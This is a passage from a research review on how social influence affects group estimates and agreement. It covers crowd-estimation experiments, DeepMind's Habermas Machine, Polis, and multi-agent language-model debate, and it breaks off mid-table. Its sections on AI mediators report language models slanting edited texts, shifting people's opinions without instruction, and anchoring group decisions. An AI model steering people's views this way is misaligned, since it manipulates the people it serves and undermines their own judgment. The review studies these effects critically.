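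The table shows what happens when four people answer 40, 60, 90 and 110 and the truth is 100. In the second, third and fourth rows, they all see the group's average of 75 and move some of the way towards it. In each of the last two rows, one person keeps their answer, and the other three see only that answer and move halfway to it.

| Who moves | Answers | Range | Average | Error of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
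| Nobody yet | 40, 60, 90, 110 | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Everyone moves halfway | 57.5, 67.5, 82.5, 92.5 | 35 | 75 | 25 |
| The two least accurate move halfway, the others a fifth | 57.5, 67.5, 87, 103 | 45.5 | 78.75 | 21.25 |
| The two most accurate move halfway, the others a fifth | 47, 63, 82.5, 92.5 | 45.5 | 71.25 | 28.75 |
| Everyone follows the person at 110 | 75, 85, 100, 110 | 35 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Everyone follows the person at 40 | 40, 50, 65, 75 | 35 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

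The range is 45.5 whether the accurate or the inaccurate people keep their estimates, although the average improves in the first case and gets worse in the second. Following the person at 110 also produces the same range as following the person at 40, but with a very different error.

In the groups with a central person, the spread of answers fell by 42%, almost as much as in the decentralised groups (43%). When the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32, measured in standard deviations of the first answers, but when that answer was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Overall, these groups did not reliably become more accurate.

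Becker and colleagues chose the central person at random, so this was close to a false-feedback test, except that the answer was real but arbitrary instead of invented. The groups mostly moved toward it anyway. Becker (2018), a thesis with the same title, reports a correlation of 0.92 between how far the central person's answer was from the group's average and how far the average then moved. An organiser could not have fixed this by putting a reliable person in the centre, because people who were accurate on one question were hardly more likely to be accurate on the next.

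The decentralised groups are a more mixed case. People who kept accurate answers contributed information that moved the average towards the truth. But the people who changed their answers would probably have moved towards a false number too.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, proposed using this pattern by giving more weight to people who resist the group. This works only when those people know more than the others, which is not always the case.

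### Does exchanging numbers reliably help?

Becker argues in his thesis that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement, and his simulations using its data support this. The two results look compatible, since the Zurich experiment found a small improvement that was not statistically significant and the other found a modest, significant one. But a larger experiment later found no improvement.

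Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) recruited 4,000 people for *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* and put them in 200 groups of 20, each of which answered one question. In half of the groups, people saw everyone's answers and the average, and revised their own answers four times. The average improved in 45% of these groups, which is not significantly different from 50%. It had improved in 61% of cases in the earlier experiments they reanalysed, including the Zurich one. Groups still tended to improve when their less accurate members revised more, but those members did so less reliably on these questions.

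The other 100 groups discussed their question in a chatroom for three minutes. Discussion improved the average 69% of the time when most members' first answers were on the same side of the average as the truth, but only 40% of the time when most were on the wrong side. Groups also did better when the person who sent the most messages had started on the right side, although talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. A chatroom is therefore a bit like a network with a central person, except that members become central by talking more. Researchers may have disagreed for so long about whether discussion beats Delphi because much depends on which questions they asked.

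Central people don't always make a crowd's estimates worse. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, called centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on people's first answers. Centralised influence produced smaller errors than decentralised influence when the first answers included a long tail of very high guesses, and larger errors when they did not. A few very high guesses can badly distort an average, but a central person picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them.

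This is a weak argument for following one person, because an organiser can deal with wild guesses by taking the median. In the Zurich experiment, the average first answer for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the median was 130, much closer to the true figure of 184.

### Five thousand people in an auditorium

So far, the organiser has combined the answers of people who all influenced one another, directly or indirectly. The organiser can instead let people influence one another only within small groups, and then average across the groups.

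Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tried this on 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. The audience first worked alone to answer eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

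The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of the first answers from all 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete data. People also improved on the four questions they had discussed, but their averages on the other four improved by less than 3%, so having a second try explains very little of the improvement.

With 1,400 independent answers, random errors should nearly cancel, so most of the remaining error must be shared. Averaging more people's answers would not remove that shared error, so the discussions must have removed it. They may have done so partly because groups threw out wild guesses that had distorted the average, although Navajas and colleagues had already removed the most extreme ones. The researchers also applied seven simple rules to the groups' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and none was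 as accurate as the real discussions.

In a smaller laboratory version with 100 students, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of how they had reached agreement, well ahead of averaging. People are not very good at knowing what influenced them, but these ratings fit the other results. This is some of the better evidence that a group can reach real agreement by talking, and it contrasts with Dalkey's smaller experiments, in which discussion more often made estimates worse.

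The discussions covered only four questions, and the laboratory version reused them. The tiny p-values in the paper come from repeatedly drawing samples from the same groups, so they don't show whether the result would hold for other questions.

The groups also failed the test of starting from different places. Answers converged within each group, but the groups' averages were further apart after the discussions than before, so what each group agreed on depended partly on who happened to be in it.

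This is why the groups had to be independent. If one group's discussion drifts too high and another's too low, an average removes much of the error. If the groups had heard one another's answers, they might all have drifted in the same direction. Suppose everyone's errors are equally large and every pair of people has errors with correlation $\rho$. Apart from any bias they all share, the average of *n* people is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

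$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between group members' errors is 0.5, five people from one group count as about 1.7 independent people, and a thousand count as just under 2. Five people from five separate groups still count as five. Navajas and colleagues found the same effect. Averaging people's final answers gave 26% less error when each person came from a different group.

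A recent experiment suggests that the method also works for language models. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had models estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs. The average of 12 group answers was more accurate than the average of 36 individual ones. Showing the models one another's numbers without discussion helped too, but much less.

### Better answers with a misleading spread

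These experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they often measure different things. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) describes social influence as helpful if it reduces individual error and harmful if it reduces diversity. Social influence usually does both. By the diversity prediction theorem, the crowd's answer improves only if individuals' average squared error falls by more than the variance of their estimates does.

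The 2017 experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola had the most favourable results of any in which people exchanged only numbers. The table shows these results for the decentralised and control groups, in standard deviations of the first answers. The last row is the error of the average divided by the spread.

| | Decentralised, first answers | Decentralised, final answers | Control, first answers | Control, final answers |
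|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the average | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Spread of answers | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Error ÷ spread | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Individual estimates became much more accurate and the crowd's answer became slightly more accurate, so the exchange helped both the participants and an organiser who wanted a single number. But the ratio of error to spread rose by more than half, which made close agreement a more misleading sign of accuracy, as in Dalkey's second rounds. Lorenz and colleagues were right about this danger, even if they underestimated how much the exchange could help.

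More rounds are unlikely to solve this. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed a proportion three times. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw the others' answers, but then only to 9.8 after they saw them again.

An organiser can report the final average, which is the better answer, alongside the spread of the first answers, since the final spread is misleading. If there are several independent groups, the differences between their final answers also indicate uncertainty. In Buenos Aires, those differences grew while the members of each group converged.

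## The Habermas Machine and AI-written group statements

When people are asked whether the UK should lower its voting age to 16, they answer in sentences. These can't be averaged like guesses at the height of the Eiffel Tower, and there is no answer to look up, so a group that wants a common answer needs somebody to write one. Researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to write these group statements.

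*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Users each deal privately with the machine and never talk to one another. The process works much like a Delphi panel, except that the controlled feedback is a paragraph instead of a median.

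### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on each question. Each member first writes an opinion privately, in 65 words on average. A language model (a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla) drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine does this four times, and the members rank the four winning drafts themselves. The same voting rule picks the group's choice from their rankings, and each member privately writes a critique of it. The machine then drafts revised statements from the critiques and the original opinions. The members rank these too, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

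The smaller model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives each statement a score $r_i$ for person *i*, and the difference between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one to the other:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i(a)-r_i(b))}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%. The score is meant to predict how much the person will agree with the statement, so the machine searches for text that the group will endorse. Its training also used participants' ratings of how well each statement was argued, regardless of their own opinion. This gives the quality of reasons a small influence, but only as participants judged it, and nothing in the system checks facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

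The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins, and a further rule deals with cases in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The developers chose this method because several nearly identical drafts cannot split the vote. But three members out of five can always outvote the other two. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) think this makes it a poor rule for finding common ground. In their example, a model drafts 99 neutral summaries and one insult to a minority, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it.

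One proposed standard would give every minority a veto in proportion to its size. Two people in a group of five are 40% of it, so they could block a statement if they both preferred more than 60% of the candidate statements to it. With 16 candidates, that means at least ten. A minority can't use its veto if the model has written too few statements that its members prefer. When Chooi and colleagues simulated voters with a language model, the Schulze method sometimes picked statements that failed this standard badly.

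### Ahead of amateur mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, where one member of each group acted as mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a generous bonus whenever the group preferred their statement to the machine's. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 readers found them clearer and more informative than the mediators' statements, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

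This modest win over amateurs covers only first drafts, because nobody wrote critiques in this experiment. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine needs seconds and a person needs several minutes. Their version of Chinchilla also did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a much newer model. Both models are now old, so that comparison is a poor guide to what a current model would do.

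### Did the statement move, or did the people?

A statement can gain support because the machine rewrites it to fit what people already think, or because people change their minds and come to agree with it. Rewriting produces agreement without convergence, as this report uses those terms, and carries little risk of pressuring anyone. When people change their minds, it matters whether they were persuaded by reasons.

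There is good evidence that revising the statements helped. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it merely because it came later and they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a test with another 50 groups. These groups wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. They preferred the statements that used their critiques.

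The critiques also seem to have moved the statements closer to the minority's views. Tessler and colleagues used software that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

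This weight describes only where a text lies on the line. A statement that took no side would lie near the middle, so it would look generous to a small minority, giving it far more weight than its share of the group. The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 could mean that the machine worked in the minority's objections, or that it made the text less committal.

People's views also shifted. Before and after each session, members said how far they agreed with a position on each question, such as "taxes are too high". The researchers measured "group agreement" as the gap between the percentage on one side and the percentage on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average rose by about eight points. One person joining the larger side adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one extra person doing so in every fifth discussion.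 In one of the three sets of groups, the share of unanimous discussions rose from 23% to 39%.

When asked directly, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and had not changed in 60%. Yet in two thirds of discussions they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. If both figures cover the same discussions, then in at least a quarter of them people said their view hadn't changed but still chose the group's statement over their own. Either the statement was a better wording of what they already believed, or it was broad enough to include their view.

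Another 75 groups served as a control. Their members read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation reduced division, because seeing other people's views alone did not. But the control groups also wrote no critiques, so they thought and wrote less about each question than the mediated groups did. A fairer control would have asked people to criticise one another's opinions.

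Another possible, less flattering explanation is that people need to see a group position before they converge, whether because it organises the arguments or because it gives them something to conform to. The control groups saw five separate views and no statement of what the group thought, while the mediated groups saw a text presented as the group's own position. In the Delphi experiment by Meijering and Tobi, people who received reasons without statistics revised as much as the others but ended up agreeing less. Statements by human mediators had a similar effect in the discussions where they beat the machine's, so the cause of the convergence is probably not peculiar to AI.

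The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. People's ratings shifted on average towards the majority, even though the statements were moving towards the minority. To test whether majority-leaning statements had caused this shift, Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more of them moved further towards the majority. They found no significant relationship, and concluded that people had changed their minds because of the statements' content rather than mere exposure to the majority's view. This is some evidence against a simple pull like that of Dalkey's median, but it is not a strong test, because the statements' lean varied only as much as the machine happened to vary it. The researchers could have set the lean themselves, as in a false-feedback test, by giving some groups a statement written from another group's opinions.

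### Nine questions for two hundred people

In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to match the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, with three weekly sessions of an hour each. There was no expert testimony. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions they did:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
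|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker than for the first two. Views on Brexit did not change. On free childcare from birth, opposition rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

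Groups that had no contact with one another shifted in the same direction. That would be a good sign if they had all found the same convincing arguments, but one machine wrote for every group, so any slant in its drafts would have pushed them all the same way. In Buenos Aires, where separate groups worked on their own, their views diverged. A simple political slant in the machine's drafts is unlikely, because national pride and easier asylum usually appeal to opposite camps. A tendency to affirm whatever proposition is under discussion would fit better, since all five shifts are towards "agree".

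Language models show something like this tendency when they edit. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*) had nine models improve people's social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning. One of them, Google's Gemma 3, made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, and the others followed broadly the same pattern. Tessler and colleagues looked for such a bias in the assembly. Groups whose statements leaned more towards "agree" moved slightly further that way, but the relationship could easily have been due to chance. Nobody asked a comparable sample the same nine questions without the machine, which would have helped to settle the question.

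A slant matters more the more often opinions pass through the machine. Tsirtsis and colleagues start from a model by Friedkin and Johnsen, which differs from DeGroot's in that person *i* always keeps some weight, $\lambda_i$, on their original opinion. They add a function $f$ for what the AI does to each opinion before others see it:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t))$$

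Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and keeps a weight of 0.2 on that opinion, while the AI moves every text a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. After many rounds, the group settles at about 0.64, a shift nearly three times as large. The AI has the same effect as an extra person who talks to everyone and never changes their mind. A Habermas Machine group sees only two sets of drafts, so a slant has little time to build up, but it would be a bigger concern over ten rounds.

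### Agreement on words

A group split over the voting age might endorse the sentence "Young people deserve a greater say in decisions that affect them, supported by better civic education." Supporters of votes at 16 can read it as a step towards their goal, and opponents can read it as an alternative, so everyone can agree with the sentence while still disagreeing about the voting age. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, raises this possibility in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, asking whether the Habermas Machine merely finds a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved.

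Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can set out where members agree and where they differ, instead of expressing a single view, and that people may endorse it as the fair outcome of a process while still disagreeing. This is a reasonable aim, and a clear list of differences would help whoever has to decide next. But members rated endorsement by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?", and a yes could mean that they shared the view, found the summary fair or saw nothing to object to. The change of sides on the separate position ratings is better evidence that the process did more than produce acceptable wording. The developers have since acknowledged that in much larger groups, seeking endorsement might lead to short, bland statements.

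Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the result "underdetermined" for this reason. People's rankings can't show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the model found a framing that everyone could accept. He suggests using the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate 20 to 40 considerations that bear on an issue and rank a few policies. For each pair of people *i* and *j*, the index compares how closely their ratings of the considerations match ($\rho(C_i,C_j)$) with how closely their policy rankings match ($\rho(P_i,P_j)$), then averages over all $n_p$ pairs:

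$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{i<j}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

If two people's policy rankings correlate at 0.9 but their considerations at only 0.1, their score is −0.6, because they support the same policies but see the issue differently. If their considerations correlate at 0.8, the score is 0.8. Two people who disagree about both can also score well, so the index doesn't measure agreement itself. In 12 citizens' assemblies with human members, the index rose by about 0.1 on average.

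Measuring the index before and after a session with the Habermas Machine would help to distinguish shared reasoning from agreement on acceptable wording. But the index is a strict standard. If one person wants fewer prisoners because prisons are expensive and another because prisons are cruel, they would score badly, even though both reasons are relevant and a policy they both support may be a good compromise.

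### A mediator that people take to be neutral

In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a concern about how objective the machine seemed to participants. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argued that people may have trusted it because they misunderstood design choices such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the model. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and if they assumed that an algorithm has no opinions, they may have read the statements as neutral reports of what the group thought and given them more weight than a colleague's draft. Sætra adds that people who make this assumption may examine the text less critically.

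This would be informational influence based on a false belief about the source. Cohen and Kugelberg called for more research on it. Researchers could easily test it by giving several groups the same statements, telling half the groups that a person wrote them, and checking whether those groups change their views less.

Other critics object that the process isolates participants. Sætra imagines citizens in separate pods settling policy through a machine, and argues that people learn what others value through friction with them. He points out that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether members came to trust or respect one another. RAND researchers in the 1960s would have answered that privacy protects people from whoever talks most, and Tessler and colleagues say much the same. But people who never have to defend a new answer may also give in more easily, as Scheibe and colleagues suspected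 of their transport class.

Some of the criticism concerns the machine's name. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured around the goal of consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with his theory. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* also examines the idea of democracy built into the system. The developers have conceded part of this. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a philosopher at a talk in February 2025 asked whether the machine helps people to reason or only refines the common ground they already have, and Tessler described the approach as "minimally deliberative". He also said that opinions on deeply entrenched issues had barely moved.

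### Later mediators, and how they steer

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2024 experiments with human groups. The closest follow-up, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), comes from other researchers at Google DeepMind and put AI facilitators into live conversations. Groups of three chatted for five minutes about how to divide money between charities. Their decisions determined how $7,200 of real donations was split, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised and one with an AI that stepped in when, for example, people agreed too soon or gave no reasons.

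The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which had little room to rise because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. But they changed what some groups decided. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the more active facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised. Parisi and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated one member's unusual proposal, which gave the group a number to anchor on. The analysis was exploratory. As in the transport class, measuring only how closely people agreed would have missed the change in what they decided.

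Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But in the transcripts, members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and people took slightly fewer turns. Satisfaction with an AI mediator is therefore weak evidence that it treated everyone fairly. This also limits what we can conclude from people liking the Habermas Machine's statements.

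A model may shift people's opinions even when nobody has instructed it to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had one-to-one spoken conversations with language models. Two models instructed to argue a side changed people's opinions, and so did one without such instructions. It moved opinions in the same direction as the more effective of the two, by nearly two fifths as much. The Habermas Machine doesn't converse with anyone, but a mediator that talked separately with each member of a group of five would have five such opportunities to influence opinion.

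*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mixed group can agree about as strongly on AI agents' language as on people's. People and AI agents met in random pairs over 40 rounds, described the same abstract shape, and then saw each other's descriptions. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the group settled on human-like language, with words like "rabbit" and "sit". When agents made up three quarters, agreement was about as strong, but the words were "triangle" and "square". People at first resisted copying partners they took to be AI, but adopted those descriptions as they became the norm. This is some evidence against the idea that people defer to machines because they think them objective, at least on this task, where the pressure came from being outnumbered.

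Some rival designs use AI only before the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI helped people think through their own opinions before they met. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme members narrowed by 0.56, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the two comparison conditions. The overall direction in which opinions moved did not differ between conditions, so there is no sign that the AI steered people towards a side. A shared slant is easier to rule out here than in the citizens' assembly, because there were groups without the AI to compare with. *Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, to save them time. Any convergence would then be among the representatives, and the people's own opinions might not have changed at all.

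Very little is known about whether the agreement lasts. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after each session. *Beyond argumentation* provides the nearest evidence. In two experiments, 5,000 Americans discussed issues such as abortion and gun control with an AI that questioned them about their reasons. People with extreme positions became more moderate, but after a month the effect persisted in only some of the results. It was concentrated among people who had been unsure of their opinions and were easily swayed by cues from political elites, which is a little worrying if one hopes that people changed their minds because of reasons. However, the conversations suggested that people had become more moderate because they considered other perspectives more.

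### Polis, which never asks anyone to revise

Polis, an online platform, looks for agreement that already exists. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Software then sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted and identifies statements that have broad support in every group. There is no second round in which people see the group's position and vote again, so nobody has to change their view.

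For each statement, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each opinion group will agree, and multiplies these chances together:

$$\text{score} = \prod_g \frac{a_g+1}{n_g+2}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on the statement and $a_g$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few votes, so that two early supporters can't send a statement to the top. Because the score is a product, a statement that one group rejects will do badly however much the others like it. This protects minorities better than the Schulze method does, but Chooi and colleagues point out that it covers only the groups the software has identified, whereas their own method would cover any set of people.

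Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and 64 support X while 60 support Y. The table shows the statements' scores under two ways of dividing these people into groups, with their votes unchanged.

| Opinion groups | Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 people | X | 54 | 10 | 0.23 |
| 60 and 40 people | Y | 36 | 24 | 0.36 |
| 50 and 50 people | X | 32 | 32 | 0.40 |
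| 50 and 50 people | Y | 30 | 30 | 0.36 |

Y ranks above X when most of X's opponents form their own group, but X ranks above Y when the software spreads them across both groups. The groups depend on how people voted on all the statements, so an organiser who adds a dozen statements on another subject could change the groups, and therefore which statement counts as common ground.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They fell into two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. Anthropic turned the statements with high scores into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. The model trained on these principles showed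 less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff, and was about as capable.

This agreement is not manufactured consensus as defined earlier, because no convergence took place. The better score on bias shows only that the principles worked well by one measure the researchers had picked, not that the public agreed on the right principles for the right reasons.

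The choice of statements can still make a population look more united than it is. If an organiser collects over a thousand statements and publishes only the ones that every group likes, the list will look like a consensus even if people are bitterly divided about the rest. Vague statements have an advantage, as they do with the Habermas Machine. Hardly anyone votes against the idea that AI should be helpful, but people who agree on that may want opposite things from it. Organisers also write the opening statements and remove some of what participants submit. Anthropic's team did both, and merged similar statements before training. They had sensible reasons, such as removing duplicates and statements that no model could follow, but each decision changed what people could agree on.

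Participants can correct for some of this by adding their own statements, which Delphi panelists rating a fixed list usually can't do. Publishing the most divisive statements next to the most popular ones would also help. To find out how much the opening statements matter, an organiser could give different ones to two random samples of the same population, then have a third sample vote on the winners from both.

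## Debates among language models

In multi-agent debate, the group is made up of language models instead of people. Several copies of a model, or several different models, each answer a question alone. Each then receives the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's. Despite the name, no model has to argue for a side, so the procedure is closer to a Delphi panel whose members read one another's reasons in full.

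Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, reporting that it improved models' reasoning and made their answers more factual. Many variants followed. Du's result did not settle whether exchanging answers improves on combining the first ones, a question Dalkey had also faced with his almanac students. This is easier to test with models than with people, because a researcher can run the same participant's next round several ways from the same starting point, with no memory carried over between versions.

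### An update rule that leaves accuracy where it was

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, built a mathematical model of how each agent (one running copy of a language model) changes its answers during a debate. Agent *i* has a positive weight $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ for each possible answer *k*. If answer 1 is correct, the agent's "belief" in it is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also the chance that the agent gives it:

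$$p_i = \frac{\alpha_i^{(1)}}{\sum_k \alpha_i^{(k)}}$$

After each round, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer, including itself. In this model, that is the correct Bayesian update if the agent treats all answers as equally good evidence.

Suppose three identical agents each put a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the only wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each agent sees the answers that all three gave.

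| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

The probability-weighted average of the four new beliefs is exactly 60%, so the exchange has made the agents no more likely to be right. But the chance that two of them give the same answer rises from 52% to 54% after one round, and would approach 59% in a very long debate. The majority vote becomes slightly less accurate, falling from 64.8% to 64.2%, because the agents' beliefs have all moved together and their errors no longer cancel as well.

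The general result needs one condition, which is that the agents whose answers agent *i* sees have the same belief on average as agent *i*. If there are *n* of them, *i* can expect to see $np_i$ right answers. With a total weight of *S* before the update, its expected new belief is

$$\frac{Sp_i + np_i}{S+n} = p_i$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The condition holds in the usual set-up, where identical agents all see one another.

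In a group of stronger and weaker models, the martingale property fails for individual agents, because the weaker ones can expect to gain from what they see and the stronger ones to lose. That doesn't by itself help the group. Choi and colleagues prove that if every agent sees every other agent and all have the same total weight, the group's collective belief is still a martingale, so another round isn't expected to raise or lower it.

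Debate can help only if the update rule does not hold and right answers influence beliefs more than wrong ones. If each right answer in the example added 2 to its weight and each wrong answer added 1, the expected belief would rise from 60% to about 66% in one round. Right answers could have this greater influence if agents can check the reasoning they read and find sound reasoning more convincing. Dalkey thought he could weakly detect the same effect among his students.

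Later work proposes several ways to make agents' belief in the correct answer drift upwards. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that this happens if agents report their confidence and that confidence correlates with being right, while a more varied group only raises the starting chance of success. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training models to criticise what they read has a similar effect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a rival theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats the first vote. The two theorems make different assumptions about the agents, so they can both be true, and only experiments can show which assumptions fit real models.

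### Debate against a simple vote

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. The table shows average accuracy for two models when each copy saw all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
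| Five agents, five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Five agents, vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but a vote without debate did better than debate. For Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from the arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other questions, both methods scored about 73%. For Llama, voting led by about two and a half points even without the arithmetic questions. Larger models, including GPT-4, gave similar results, with voting and debate mostly scoring close together.

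Some of debate's early success may have come from the way researchers marked the answers. Choi and colleagues found that debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67% when they used the earlier method of extracting final answers from the models' text. That method missed some correct answers and marked them wrong. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

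The martingale model fits the individual agents' accuracy only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe this accuracy as essentially flat across rounds, and it was on most of the question sets. But the accuracy of Qwen's agents on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, which suggests that those agents found wrong answers more persuasive than right ones.

In one variant, an agent that gave the right answer at any point kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%, so agents in ordinary debate were reaching right answers and then abandoning them. The variant can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer. Two practical versions made agents stick with the majority's answer more often. They improved on ordinary debate but on average still did worse than the plain vote, so much of their benefit may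 have come from undoing the debate's effects.

Newer models may be better at telling good reasoning from bad. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, as the martingale model predicts, but copies of the more recent Qwen3-4B did better than the vote in round after round. This evidence comes from only two small models, but it is a reason to treat the theorem as a baseline for agents that consider only how many others hold each answer, rather than as a law about debate.

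### Why an agent changes its answer

An agent may change its answer because of what it read or because it was asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these causes with a version of RAND's no-feedback control group. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering many academic subjects. On 1,040 of the questions where the agents disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

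This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. Hao and colleagues sorted the changes by the least exposure that produced them:

| When the answer changed | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
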